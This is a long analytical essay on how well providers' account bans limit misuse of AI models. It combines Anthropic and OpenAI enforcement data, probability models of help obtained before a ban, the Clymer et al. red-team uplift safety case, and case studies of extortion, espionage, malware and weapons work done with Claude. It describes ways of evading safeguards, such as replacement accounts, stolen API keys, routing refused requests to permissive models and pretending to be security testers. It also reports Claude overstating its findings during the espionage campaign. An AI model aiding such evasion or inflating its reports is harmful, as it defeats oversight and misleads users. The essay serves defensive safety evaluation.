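OpenAI also offers developers a more precise tool, the safety identifier, a code that represents one end user in each of that user's requests. If OpenAI suspects a violation, it may delay the user's answer while it runs further checks, and if the checks fail, the user receives nothing. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and the guide mentions no seven-day wait. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block lasts. That is a good reason to require strong evidence before imposing one.

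Anthropic publishes a range of penalties but no timetable for them. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, from the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, quotes an earlier version of the policy under which Anthropic could "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. ConductAtlas reports that the version in force since November 12, 2026 adds warnings. This was probably a small change in practice, since Anthropic had already named warnings among its measures in February 2025. The company can also remove a single capability. When it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it prepared a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

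Warnings suit people who broke a rule carelessly. A warning mainly alerts determined misusers that the provider has noticed them, and gives them time to open a second account before they lose the first.

### Mapping an operation before closing it

Anthropic's threat intelligence team says it detects suspicious activity, investigates what the user was doing, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then bans the accounts involved. Afterwards it uses the findings to improve the company's safeguards and shares some findings with governments and other investigators. The order need not be rigid, since investigators can close one account while they study another, but it suggests that Anthropic often wants to understand an operation before ending it. Its investigation of one espionage campaign in 2025 took ten days.

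A provider may wait to ban an account because a ban alerts the people behind it. If they run ten accounts and the provider closes one, they know they have been careless and can change how they use the other nine. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts, but somebody has to find them first.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. An operation plans to use ten accounts for 30 days. If the provider closes one account after a day and never finds the other nine, the operation gets 1 + 9 × 30 = 271 account-days of use. If the provider instead watches for five days, finds all ten and closes them together, the operation gets 10 × 5 = 50. Waiting remains the better choice as long as finding all ten takes no more than 27 days.

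That result assumes every day of access is equally useful to the operation. For a propaganda campaign this may be nearly true. But if the operation needs one working program and the model is likely to supply it on day 2, watching for five days is a mistake, however many accounts it uncovers. A provider can reduce the risk by blocking the most dangerous answers while it investigates, though a sudden run of refusals may also alert the users.

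### Appeals and ban figures

A banned user of either company can appeal. The company then reviews its own decision and either confirms the ban or restores the account. An appeal can correct a mistaken ban, but only after a harmless user has lost access, and it cannot reveal misusers whom the provider never caught.

Anthropic, which publishes half-yearly totals, reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The count fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026), and jumped to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

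| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day. At ten minutes per ban, Anthropic would need more than 1,300 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software probably closes most of these accounts without individual review, or staff close them in large batches. The careful human judgement OpenAI describes is more plausible for serious cases than for most bans.

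Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it expanded. Alternatively, the company may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or it may have begun to ban kinds of accounts whose owners can more easily show that they did nothing wrong. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

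They also give only a minimum for the number of mistakes. Even if each appeal came from a different account, more than 96 percent of the banned accounts produced no appeal. Applying the latest reversal rate to all of them would surely give a poor estimate (about 1.2 million wrongful bans), because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than fraudsters with hundreds of disposable accounts.

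The totals are also hard to compare over time. The first two reports describe bans for breaking the usage policy, which covers harmful uses. The two later ones also mention the company's terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who used Claude from an unsupported country to plan a holiday could therefore appear in the same total as someone who used it to write malicious software. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth comes from dangerous misuse.

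The most important omission for judging bans as protection is the time to ban. The total of 11.4 million banned accounts would be the same whether they lasted an hour or a month on average. It also counts accounts, not people, so a fraudster who returns nine times after a first ban can add ten to it.

The number of bans is also not enough to calculate a failure probability, which requires the number of misusers the provider missed as well as the number it caught. A provider that reports 100 bans fails about one time in 11 if there were 110 misusers, but 99 times in 100 if there were 10,000.

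Anthropic's finances are a better clue to the delay. In October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of the $33.242 billion in revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

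Anthropic earned this money before it limited or ended the customers' access. These customers evidently used its services a great deal, so the company probably did not catch most of them at their first attempt. According to the filing, finding and responding to violations can take time, and some users may return through replacement accounts. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink.

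The estimate still cannot be converted to days. It covers violations of commercial terms as well as dangerous misuse, and a customer who broke one rule may have spent most of the money on permitted work. It also leaves out customers whose violations Anthropic has not discovered, so better monitoring could raise the figure even if behaviour did not change. The estimate does show that a provider earns money from a customer who misuses its service until it bans them. Anthropic warns investors that stricter enforcement may slow its growth.

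### Business accounts and missing records

Monitoring works best when the provider can tell users apart and review what each of them did, but it often can't do this for the users of its business customers. Suppose the password thief leaves the chatbot and signs up for a small company's writing app, which sends its users' requests to OpenAI. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers to such companies but does not require them. Without one, the thief's requests arrive mixed with those of every other user of the app. A classifier can still flag a single request, but OpenAI cannot easily see that ten suspicious requests came from one person, and it cannot ban that person without cutting off the company.

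Identifiers leave gaps even when developers use them. They do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's services, so a developer has to send the same identifier with both text and image requests. If the developer forgets, one user can look like two. A blocked user may also open a new account with the app and receive a new identifier. OpenAI tells developers to set up controls against this, so preventing re-registration falls to companies that may have no staff for it.

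Some detection covers only the provider's own products. Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own products, such as its chatbot, against databases of known child abuse material. Its description of that check does not cover apps that other companies build on Claude, where the developer may be responsible for checking.

Businesses also have good reasons not to want the provider to read what is in their accounts. A hospital does not want a technology company's staff to read its patients' records, and a law firm owes its clients confidentiality. A provider that wants their business has a reason to inspect their accounts less readily than those of the general public, even though a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen login can misuse a business account too.

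The difficulty is greatest when a customer arranges for the provider to keep no record of its requests and answers. A real-time classifier can still check each request. But if a request on Friday looks suspicious, investigators cannot look up what the same user asked on Monday, and software cannot summarise the user's activity over the past month. Any ban then has to rest on what the classifier caught at the time and what the customer or an outsider reports.

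## Calculating how much help is obtained before a ban

A provider could estimate how much help a misuser gets before a ban if it knew how often its monitoring catches a harmful request and how long the ban then takes. Outsiders rarely have either number, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly the estimate depends on the length of the misuser's project.

### One project on one account

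Suppose a harmful project needs R equally useful answers from a chatbot, and the user has only one account. Each request triggers enforcement with probability q, regardless of earlier requests. This is an illustration, not an estimate of how any provider performs.

If the provider bans the user after delivering the answer that gave them away, the user keeps that answer. A ban triggered by the last request therefore comes too late, and only the first R − 1 requests can stop the project. The chance of finishing is

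(1 − q)^(R − 1).

If the provider also withholds the answer that triggered the ban, the user gets all R answers only if every request passes unnoticed, and the chance of that falls to (1 − q)^R. The table assumes q = 0.1, meaning that one request in ten triggers enforcement.

| Answers needed | Chance of finishing, ban after delivery | Chance of finishing, triggering answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
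| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Only withholding the answer helps against the one-answer project, because a ban comes too late. Against the 20-answer project, a ban stops about 86 of every 100 users, and also withholding the answer that triggers it stops about one more. If the ban follows delivery, users who fail still get some of the answers. The average across all users is (1 − (1 − q)^R) / q, or 8.8 of the 20.

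Reviewers take time, so suppose the user receives d more answers between the flag and the ban. The exponent becomes R − 1 − d, but it never falls below zero, because the chance of finishing can't exceed 1. For the 20-answer project:

| Further answers before the ban (d) | Chance of finishing | Average answers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.229 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 16.5 |
| 15 | 0.656 | 19.1 |
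| 19 or more | 1.0 | 20 |

A ban that comes 19 answers after the flag is worthless even if the first request raised the flag. Someone who collects three answers a day would get 21 in a week, so a provider that took a week to act on a flag, and blocked nothing in the meantime, would never stop this project.

Waiting for a second flag has a similar effect. If the provider closes the account only after monitoring flags two of the user's requests, the chance of finishing rises from 0.135 to 0.42, even with no delay after the second flag.

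The most doubtful assumption is that every request carries the same independent risk of detection. Suppose half of the misusers have found a wording that the monitoring never catches, while the other half trigger it one time in five. The average detection rate is still one in ten, but the chance of getting all 20 answers is now 0.51, nearly four times as high, because everyone in the first group succeeds and almost everyone in the second fails. A provider that measured only the average would badly overestimate how well its bans work.

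### When the decisive answers come early or late

In practice, some answers are more useful than others. Suppose that five of the 20 answers contain 80 percent of the useful help, and the other 15 contain the rest. The table shows how much of the help an average user obtains, again with q = 0.1.

| Where the most useful answers come | Help obtained, ban at once | Help obtained, ban after five more answers |
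|---|---|---|
| First five answers | 72% | 91% |
| Spread evenly over all 20 | 44% | 65% |
| Last five answers | 24% | 38% |

The same ban removes about three quarters of the help in one project and about a quarter in another. If the whole project depends on a single answer, R should be the position of that answer, not the total number of requests. A user who needs only the third answer gets it with probability 0.81 if the ban is immediate, and with certainty if the ban comes five answers later.

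The decisive requests may also be the ones most likely to reveal misuse. Suppose three of the 20 requests are openly dangerous and each has a 50% chance of triggering enforcement, while the other 17 look harmless and each has a 2% chance. If a ban takes effect only after the answer is delivered, a user who asks the three dangerous questions first gets all three answers with probability 0.25, and one who asks them last does so with probability 0.18. Early help is then much less of a problem for the provider, although the user keeps the last dangerous answer even if it triggers a ban.

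Research suggests that AI help matters most at several stages of a cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and estimates the largest gains in getting into the victim's system, running malicious code there, and causing the final damage. These steps range from near the start of an attack to its end, and the pattern varied between kinds of attack. Most of the estimates came from language models standing in for experts, so they are weak evidence about any single step.

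Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that tests on the simulated network The Last Ones found bottlenecks in moving between machines and in taking data out, both of which come after the attacker has a foothold. For biological weapons, they expect language models to help most with planning and reading the literature, and less with steps that need materials or practical skill. If they are right, much of the help comes early, and a ban prevents little of it.

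According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone gain troubleshooting support as well as information. They can't collect troubleshooting advice in advance because they don't yet know what will go wrong, so a ban during the practical work could still take away help they need. The review recommends separately measuring help with planning, troubleshooting and recovery from failure. A provider would need the same measurements to judge its bans.

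### The uplift model

In the one-account model, a ban ends the project. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead ask how much time safeguards add to a harmful project, and how many people will give up as a result. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a set level. The paper sketches one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help with large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

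The people it considers are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The model combines two curves:

- The time-cost curve, p(t), gives a novice's chance of success after spending time t on the attempt. It has three versions: p_none if nobody has the assistant, p_pre if the assistant answers everything, and p_post if it has safeguards.
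- The willingness to spend time, f_T(t), describes how long novices will keep going. Many might give up after a month and a few might continue for half a year.

For any of the three versions, the risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral takes each length of time, multiplies the chance of success by the share of novices who spend that long, and adds up the results. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

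Safeguards enter through the evasion time, E(r), which is the total time a user spends getting around them to obtain r answers. It is a random variable because some people are better at this than others. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing stands in the way, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. The central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

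A novice who has obtained r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but safeguards add E(r) to the time needed to obtain those answers. If 30 answers take 30 days without safeguards and evasion adds 60 days, a novice facing safeguards has the same chance of success after 90 days as a novice without them has after 30.

An example with invented numbers shows how this becomes a risk estimate. Novices make one request a day. Evading the filters adds another day per answer, and replacing banned accounts adds one more day per answer on average. The percentages in the table are chances of success.

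| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Filters but no bans | Filters and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 15% | 0.5% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 180 days | 5% | 2% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.175 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

The filters reduce the successes from 3 per 100 attempts to 0.86, and the bans reduce them further to 0.35. Without any AI, 0.175 per 100 attempts would succeed, so the remaining uplift is 0.35 − 0.175 = 0.175 successes per 100 attempts. With the bans, none of the 30-day novices succeed, and more than half of the remaining successes come from the most patient 5 percent.

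The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant that answers everything, apparently by mistake. The definitions call for p_none. With p_pre, the example's uplift would be 0.35 − 3.0 = −2.65, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented attacks. The uplift could never be positive, because safeguards only slow people down, so p_post never exceeds p_pre. The formulas above use p_none.

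### A ban as lost time

To estimate E(r), the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. The team works through a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent the route to harm. For each request, the developer scores the answer the team obtains from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected assistant's answer) and records how long the team took to get it.

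A red team that keeps losing its accounts during a test spends less time looking for weaknesses, and the results vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose two tests. In the main one, the developer closes no accounts. It tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty lowers their score, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

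The ban test determines the size of the penalty. A second red team tries to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts, and the developer measures how long this takes. Real misusers may also use illegal methods that a red team can't, so experts adjust the estimate for those. The developer needs to run the test only once for a given set of identity checks, and existing studies may already contain the answer.

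Suppose a red team member spends 20 days evading the filters to obtain 20 answers, and would have lost four accounts doing so. If replacing an account takes five days in the ban test, the developer adds 4 × 5 = 20 days, so E(20) is 40 days, the rate used in the example above. If a replacement took an hour, the penalty would be four hours, and the successes per 100 attempts would go back to almost 0.86. If it took 50 days, the penalty would be 200 days, longer than even the most patient novices in the example would keep trying.

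In this model, a ban delays the user but doesn't stop them, because they keep every answer obtained before the ban and carry on from there. A user who needs 20 answers finishes 13.5 percent of the time in the one-account model. If the same user can always open another account, they finish every time, after 1.9 bans on average, as long as they are willing to spend the extra time.

This probably overstates how many people continue after a ban. A paid red team member loses only a few days' credit, but a real misuser may stop for fear that the police will come next. That fear would be reasonable, because the paper's hypothetical developer warns users before banning them and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Replacing an account may also cost money instead of time, in which case the developer has to decide how many days a given sum should count as.

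The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the combined result as a picture of how much safeguards slow misusers down.

### Three months to respond

Safeguards can also stop working after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that anyone can apply to any request to get the answer an unprotected assistant would give. Novices start their attempts at random times over the life of the service. At a chosen moment all safeguards fail, and from then on every novice progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant.

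Novices who have already started keep the progress they have made. In the invented example, someone who has spent 90 days working against filters and bans has a 1 percent chance of success, the same as an unhindered novice after 30 days. Thirty days after the jailbreak, their chance is 4 percent, the same as an unhindered novice's after 60 days. Without the jailbreak, it would still be below 2 percent.

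In the paper's simulation, the risk exceeds the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so it would act in time. It would do this by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings, so neither number is a measurement. The paper's printed pseudo-code appears to count a novice's earlier progress twice after the jailbreak. If the simulation ran that way, it made the risk rise too quickly, and the correct interval for those settings would be longer than three months.

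The one-month response also differs from the time to ban because it concerns a failure that affects every user at once, while a ban removes one user. The simulation assumes that after the jailbreak the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards, so it counts no protection from bans. That may be too pessimistic if reviewers can still recognise misuse that the filters miss. But at a provider like Anthropic, whose blocks and bans share classifiers, one jailbreak may well defeat both.

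The three-month figure depends on novices needing a long time. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. This clearly applies to an agent that takes over a company network in 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the median test run.

### Assumptions and limits

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
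2. A fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time success requires.
5. Safeguards do not change which requests novices make, or in what order.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make every one conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. For the sixth, the developer can set the daily number of useful answers to the most that any stage of the project might need. The paper's example uses three a day.

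The fifth assumption matters most for bans. A novice who fears losing the account may save the dangerous questions for last or ask them somewhere else. The test is conservative because it lets the red team take the requests in any order and start with the easiest. Real misusers often can't do this, since one step depends on another. The paper suggests more realistic versions, such as giving the red team requests in the order a novice would need them, or scoring the team by the stage at which it did worst. Unlike the simple version, these would show a developer whether bans tend to come before or after the decisive stage.

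The second and third assumptions can fail together. If a working jailbreak spreads online, it may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, and everyone who uses it succeeds or fails for the same reason. To detect this, the developer is supposed to keep testing after release and let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as misusers can.

The model fits poorly when a few requests give a user enough help to cause harm. E(r) is then small, and a ban doesn't increase it if the user already has the last answer they need. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to make for such harms, and they leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem. Representative requests are also hard to choose when there are many routes to the same harm.

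They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but believe an uncertain model is generally better than none. Conservative estimates don't fully solve the problem of uncertainty, because a developer that overstates every input may raise alarms over risks that are actually small.

The hardest inputs to estimate are p_none and p_pre, because nobody can run a realistic trial of mass murder. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should routinely measure how much more harm people could cause with an advanced model than with conventional tools, which is roughly the gap between those two curves. Forecasts offer a cruder estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if language models gained several specified abilities.

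A large gain in one skill may raise the overall risk much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a large outbreak would become only twice as likely. Presumably people would still struggle with other steps. A developer that put the fivefold figure straight into p_pre would overstate both the danger and the benefit of its bans.

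### Later models

Time plays a smaller part in more recent models of misuse. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly losses from a cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They leave out safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers could get around them in 2025. They suggest later adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the AI model's abilities.

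Such a factor suits a real-time block better than a ban, because an attacker whom the provider bans halfway through an attack had access for the first half. A ban could instead be represented by a separate factor for each step, close to 1 for the early steps and smaller for the later ones. For example, in the one-account model with q = 0.1 and an immediate ban, an attacker gets the fifth answer with probability 0.656 and the twentieth with probability 0.135.

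For open-weight models, where bans are impossible, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats built-in safeguards as deterring only a share of opportunistic misuse, since skilled users can remove them. It also subtracts the trouble they cause people using the model for defence. Like Clymer and colleagues' treatment of bans, this approach credits a safeguard only with discouraging people who would not make much effort.

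Anterola and colleagues come closest to including bans. They calculate how exposed the world is to a model's harmful abilities under different kinds of access:

exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

Ordinary public access has an exposure of 1. Detection failure is a multiplier in the formula, so halving it halves the exposure, apart from the leakage added at the end. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, ordinary public access would add an estimated $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. To bring this below $1 billion, the safeguards together would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under ordinary public access.

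These figures are rough because the exposure values are the authors' own guesses and the calculation starts from an estimate of current cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Across that range, the target varies from about 0.7 to 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives defenders, and it may understate the number of attacks if agents can launch them without waiting for people. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to set a numerical limit.

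The formula doesn't include the time to a ban, but the one-account model can give a rough equivalent. Suppose that bans alone had to achieve the reduction to 1.5 percent, that detection failure meant the chance of finishing before a ban, and that nobody came back through another account. For a 20-answer project, monitoring would have to catch each request with a probability of about 0.20, or 0.26 with a delay of five answers. The required probability would be about 0.65 for a five-answer project and 0.985 for a two-answer project. No detection rate would be high enough for a one-answer project.

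## What banned users had already obtained

Providers have described some of the operations they shut down, and these descriptions show how much help users can get before a ban. The most detailed come from Anthropic's threat intelligence team. To judge each ban, it helps to know how long the account was active, what the model had delivered or done, what the ban stopped, and what remained afterwards.

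### Stolen data and lasting access

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health services, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and victims were given two or three days to pay.

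Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. The criminal lost an agent that had been doing the work of a team, so the ban may well have spared later victims. It did little for the first 17, because the criminal already had patient records, bank details and social security numbers and could publish or sell them without AI. The ban therefore came too late for these victims even if harm is counted only once they pay or their data appears online. Anthropic does not disclose how many victims paid, whether the criminal published anything, or how long the accounts had been active.

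Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers had posed as security professionals running legitimate tests, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

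Anthropic closed accounts as it found them during the ten-day investigation, so some may have stayed active until near the end. In two examples from Anthropic, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Human approval took another 7 to 30 minutes in total. At that pace, an agent working without a break could go from a first scan to sorted data more than 20 times in ten days. The group achieved far less. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

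The bans stopped the group from using those accounts against more targets, but they could not undo the successful intrusions. In the database example, Claude created an extra user account that the attackers could use to return, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. Such access remains until the victim removes it, even if the attackers can no longer use Claude. Anthropic does not disclose when the campaign began. MITRE, a nonprofit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, dates it to September 2025, so it would have run for about two weeks at most before Anthropic noticed.

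Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also created new logins inside victims' systems, so changing the stolen passwords would not necessarily keep them out.

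Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to the affiliates, but some of the attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a company's own software use Claude, and ran their attacks at the owners' expense. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. A provider that revokes a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, and a thief with several keys can switch to another. The hacktivist also published a search engine on the dark web that exposes people linked to a political movement, and cutting off the hacktivist's access to Claude would not take it offline.

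### Software that runs without the provider

A user who has a finished program may no longer need an account. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can produce a file on any telephone number without requiring a warrant, and it runs on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that the ban disrupted only the design work and did not affect the platform already in use. If the harm to be prevented is mass surveillance, the ban was mitigation at best. It may make the platform harder to extend or repair, although the local models could do some of that work.

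Malware can also circulate before a reviewer looks at the account. In a case from the August 2025 report, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and Britain, so Anthropic suspected that someone was already using the malware against victims. A ban the same day would have stopped only later versions.

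Another criminal, based in Britain, sold ransomware, which encrypts victims' files until they pay, on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write it without Claude. Anthropic banned the account, which presumably made it harder for the seller to fix or improve the product, but the buyers still had their copies. They may never have used Claude themselves, in which case Anthropic had no accounts of theirs to close.

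Knowledge of a software flaw also outlasts a ban. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, one part of this programme produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a single month, or about three a week. Banning the group a week earlier might have denied it about three, but it would have kept those it had already found. Each real flaw stays useful until the manufacturer repairs it and customers install the repair.

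### Projects that still needed the model

In other cases the user still had work to do when the account closed. A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude as a software team for three weapons programmes, including one for a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group's test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to Claude to try to find out why.

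A ban at that point could deprive the group of troubleshooting help it still needed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so it could keep testing designs without Claude. The ban probably delayed the programmes, though outsiders can't tell whether by weeks or years. Anthropic does not disclose how long the group used Claude or whether Claude gave it a useful answer about the failed test.

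A team of Russian freelancers also lost access partway through a project. They began work on a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, so they had at most about 15 weeks before the end of the period the September report covers. Claude saved its code directly into the team's files, and the team had already loaded some of the software onto real circuit boards. A defence researcher in China had reached the twelfth version of a program for choosing air-defence targets, and was already running another AI model on an internal network alongside Claude, so a ban meant relying more on that model.

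In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account that someone was using to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its makers had used its later stages on real people. A ban this early can prevent harm, provided that the makers do not finish the system with another model.

A ban can also make it harder for attackers to recover from setbacks. One espionage operation in the September 2026 report matches Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Without the agents, copies already on victims' computers would keep working until defenders learned to recognise them. The attackers would then have to rewrite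 the malware by hand or with another model. The benefit of a ban may therefore be delayed, and a ban would not recover what the attackers had already taken, including more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the operation, but not how many accounts it closed or when.

North Koreans who held remote programming jobs under false identities were unusually dependent on Claude. Their salaries help to pay for weapons programmes. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, they seemed unable to write basic code or professional messages without help, and about 80 percent of their use was consistent with active employment. A ban takes away help they need every working day. But most of that help was with ordinary web development, which many other models can do, so they may have lost little more than the time it took to sign up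 elsewhere.

Anthropic stopped a different North Korean group before it received any help from Claude. The group, which hacks software developers through fake job offers, opened four accounts on October 22, 2024, using internet addresses that researchers had already linked to North Korea. Automated checks closed two accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without making a request. This prevented the group from misusing Claude, but there is much less reason to think it protected software developers, because outside researchers found that the wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims, apparently without Claude.

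### Research that resumed within days

In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could affect how it spreads and whether it evades the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had withheld this help before anyone considered a ban.

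The investigation that followed uncovered a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. Its users could still reach Claude through partner services that keep no records. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

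Clymer and colleagues model the value of a ban as the time a user needs to replace the account. Here the replacement took days, while a programme of virus research normally takes months or years, so it is hard to see how the ban slowed the research. Anthropic did learn more about the platform when the operator returned, which may help it design better safeguards.

The length of a user's access is also a poor guide to how much help they get. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu experiments. All of this took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work, and Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. Banning the researcher a week earlier might have changed little. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for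 poxvirus research in about an hour, and a ban the next day would have come too late to prevent it.

These scientists may have intended no harm, since the same experiments can help develop vaccines. Anthropic does not claim that anyone was building a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) cites an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons. If nobody was planning an attack, a ban could not have prevented one. An analyst would have to assess the ban against another harm, such as the creation of a more dangerous virus, which could also escape from a laboratory by accident.

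### Harm that grows with output

Propaganda and fraud usually do harm with each message, so an earlier ban nearly always prevents more of it. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 real users. The operation involved about 2.36 million messages over those two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day, so each day of delay would have added about that many. Anthropic closed the accounts, but this did not refund the users who had paid to message the personas. Anthropic does not disclose how much they spent.

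Anthropic describes another case as an early success. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most drew little response, and Anthropic says it acted before the network found a real audience. But the sites were already publishing nearly identical articles within minutes of one another on September 11, 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. The ban therefore came before the network had many readers, but after it had run for at least 11 weeks.

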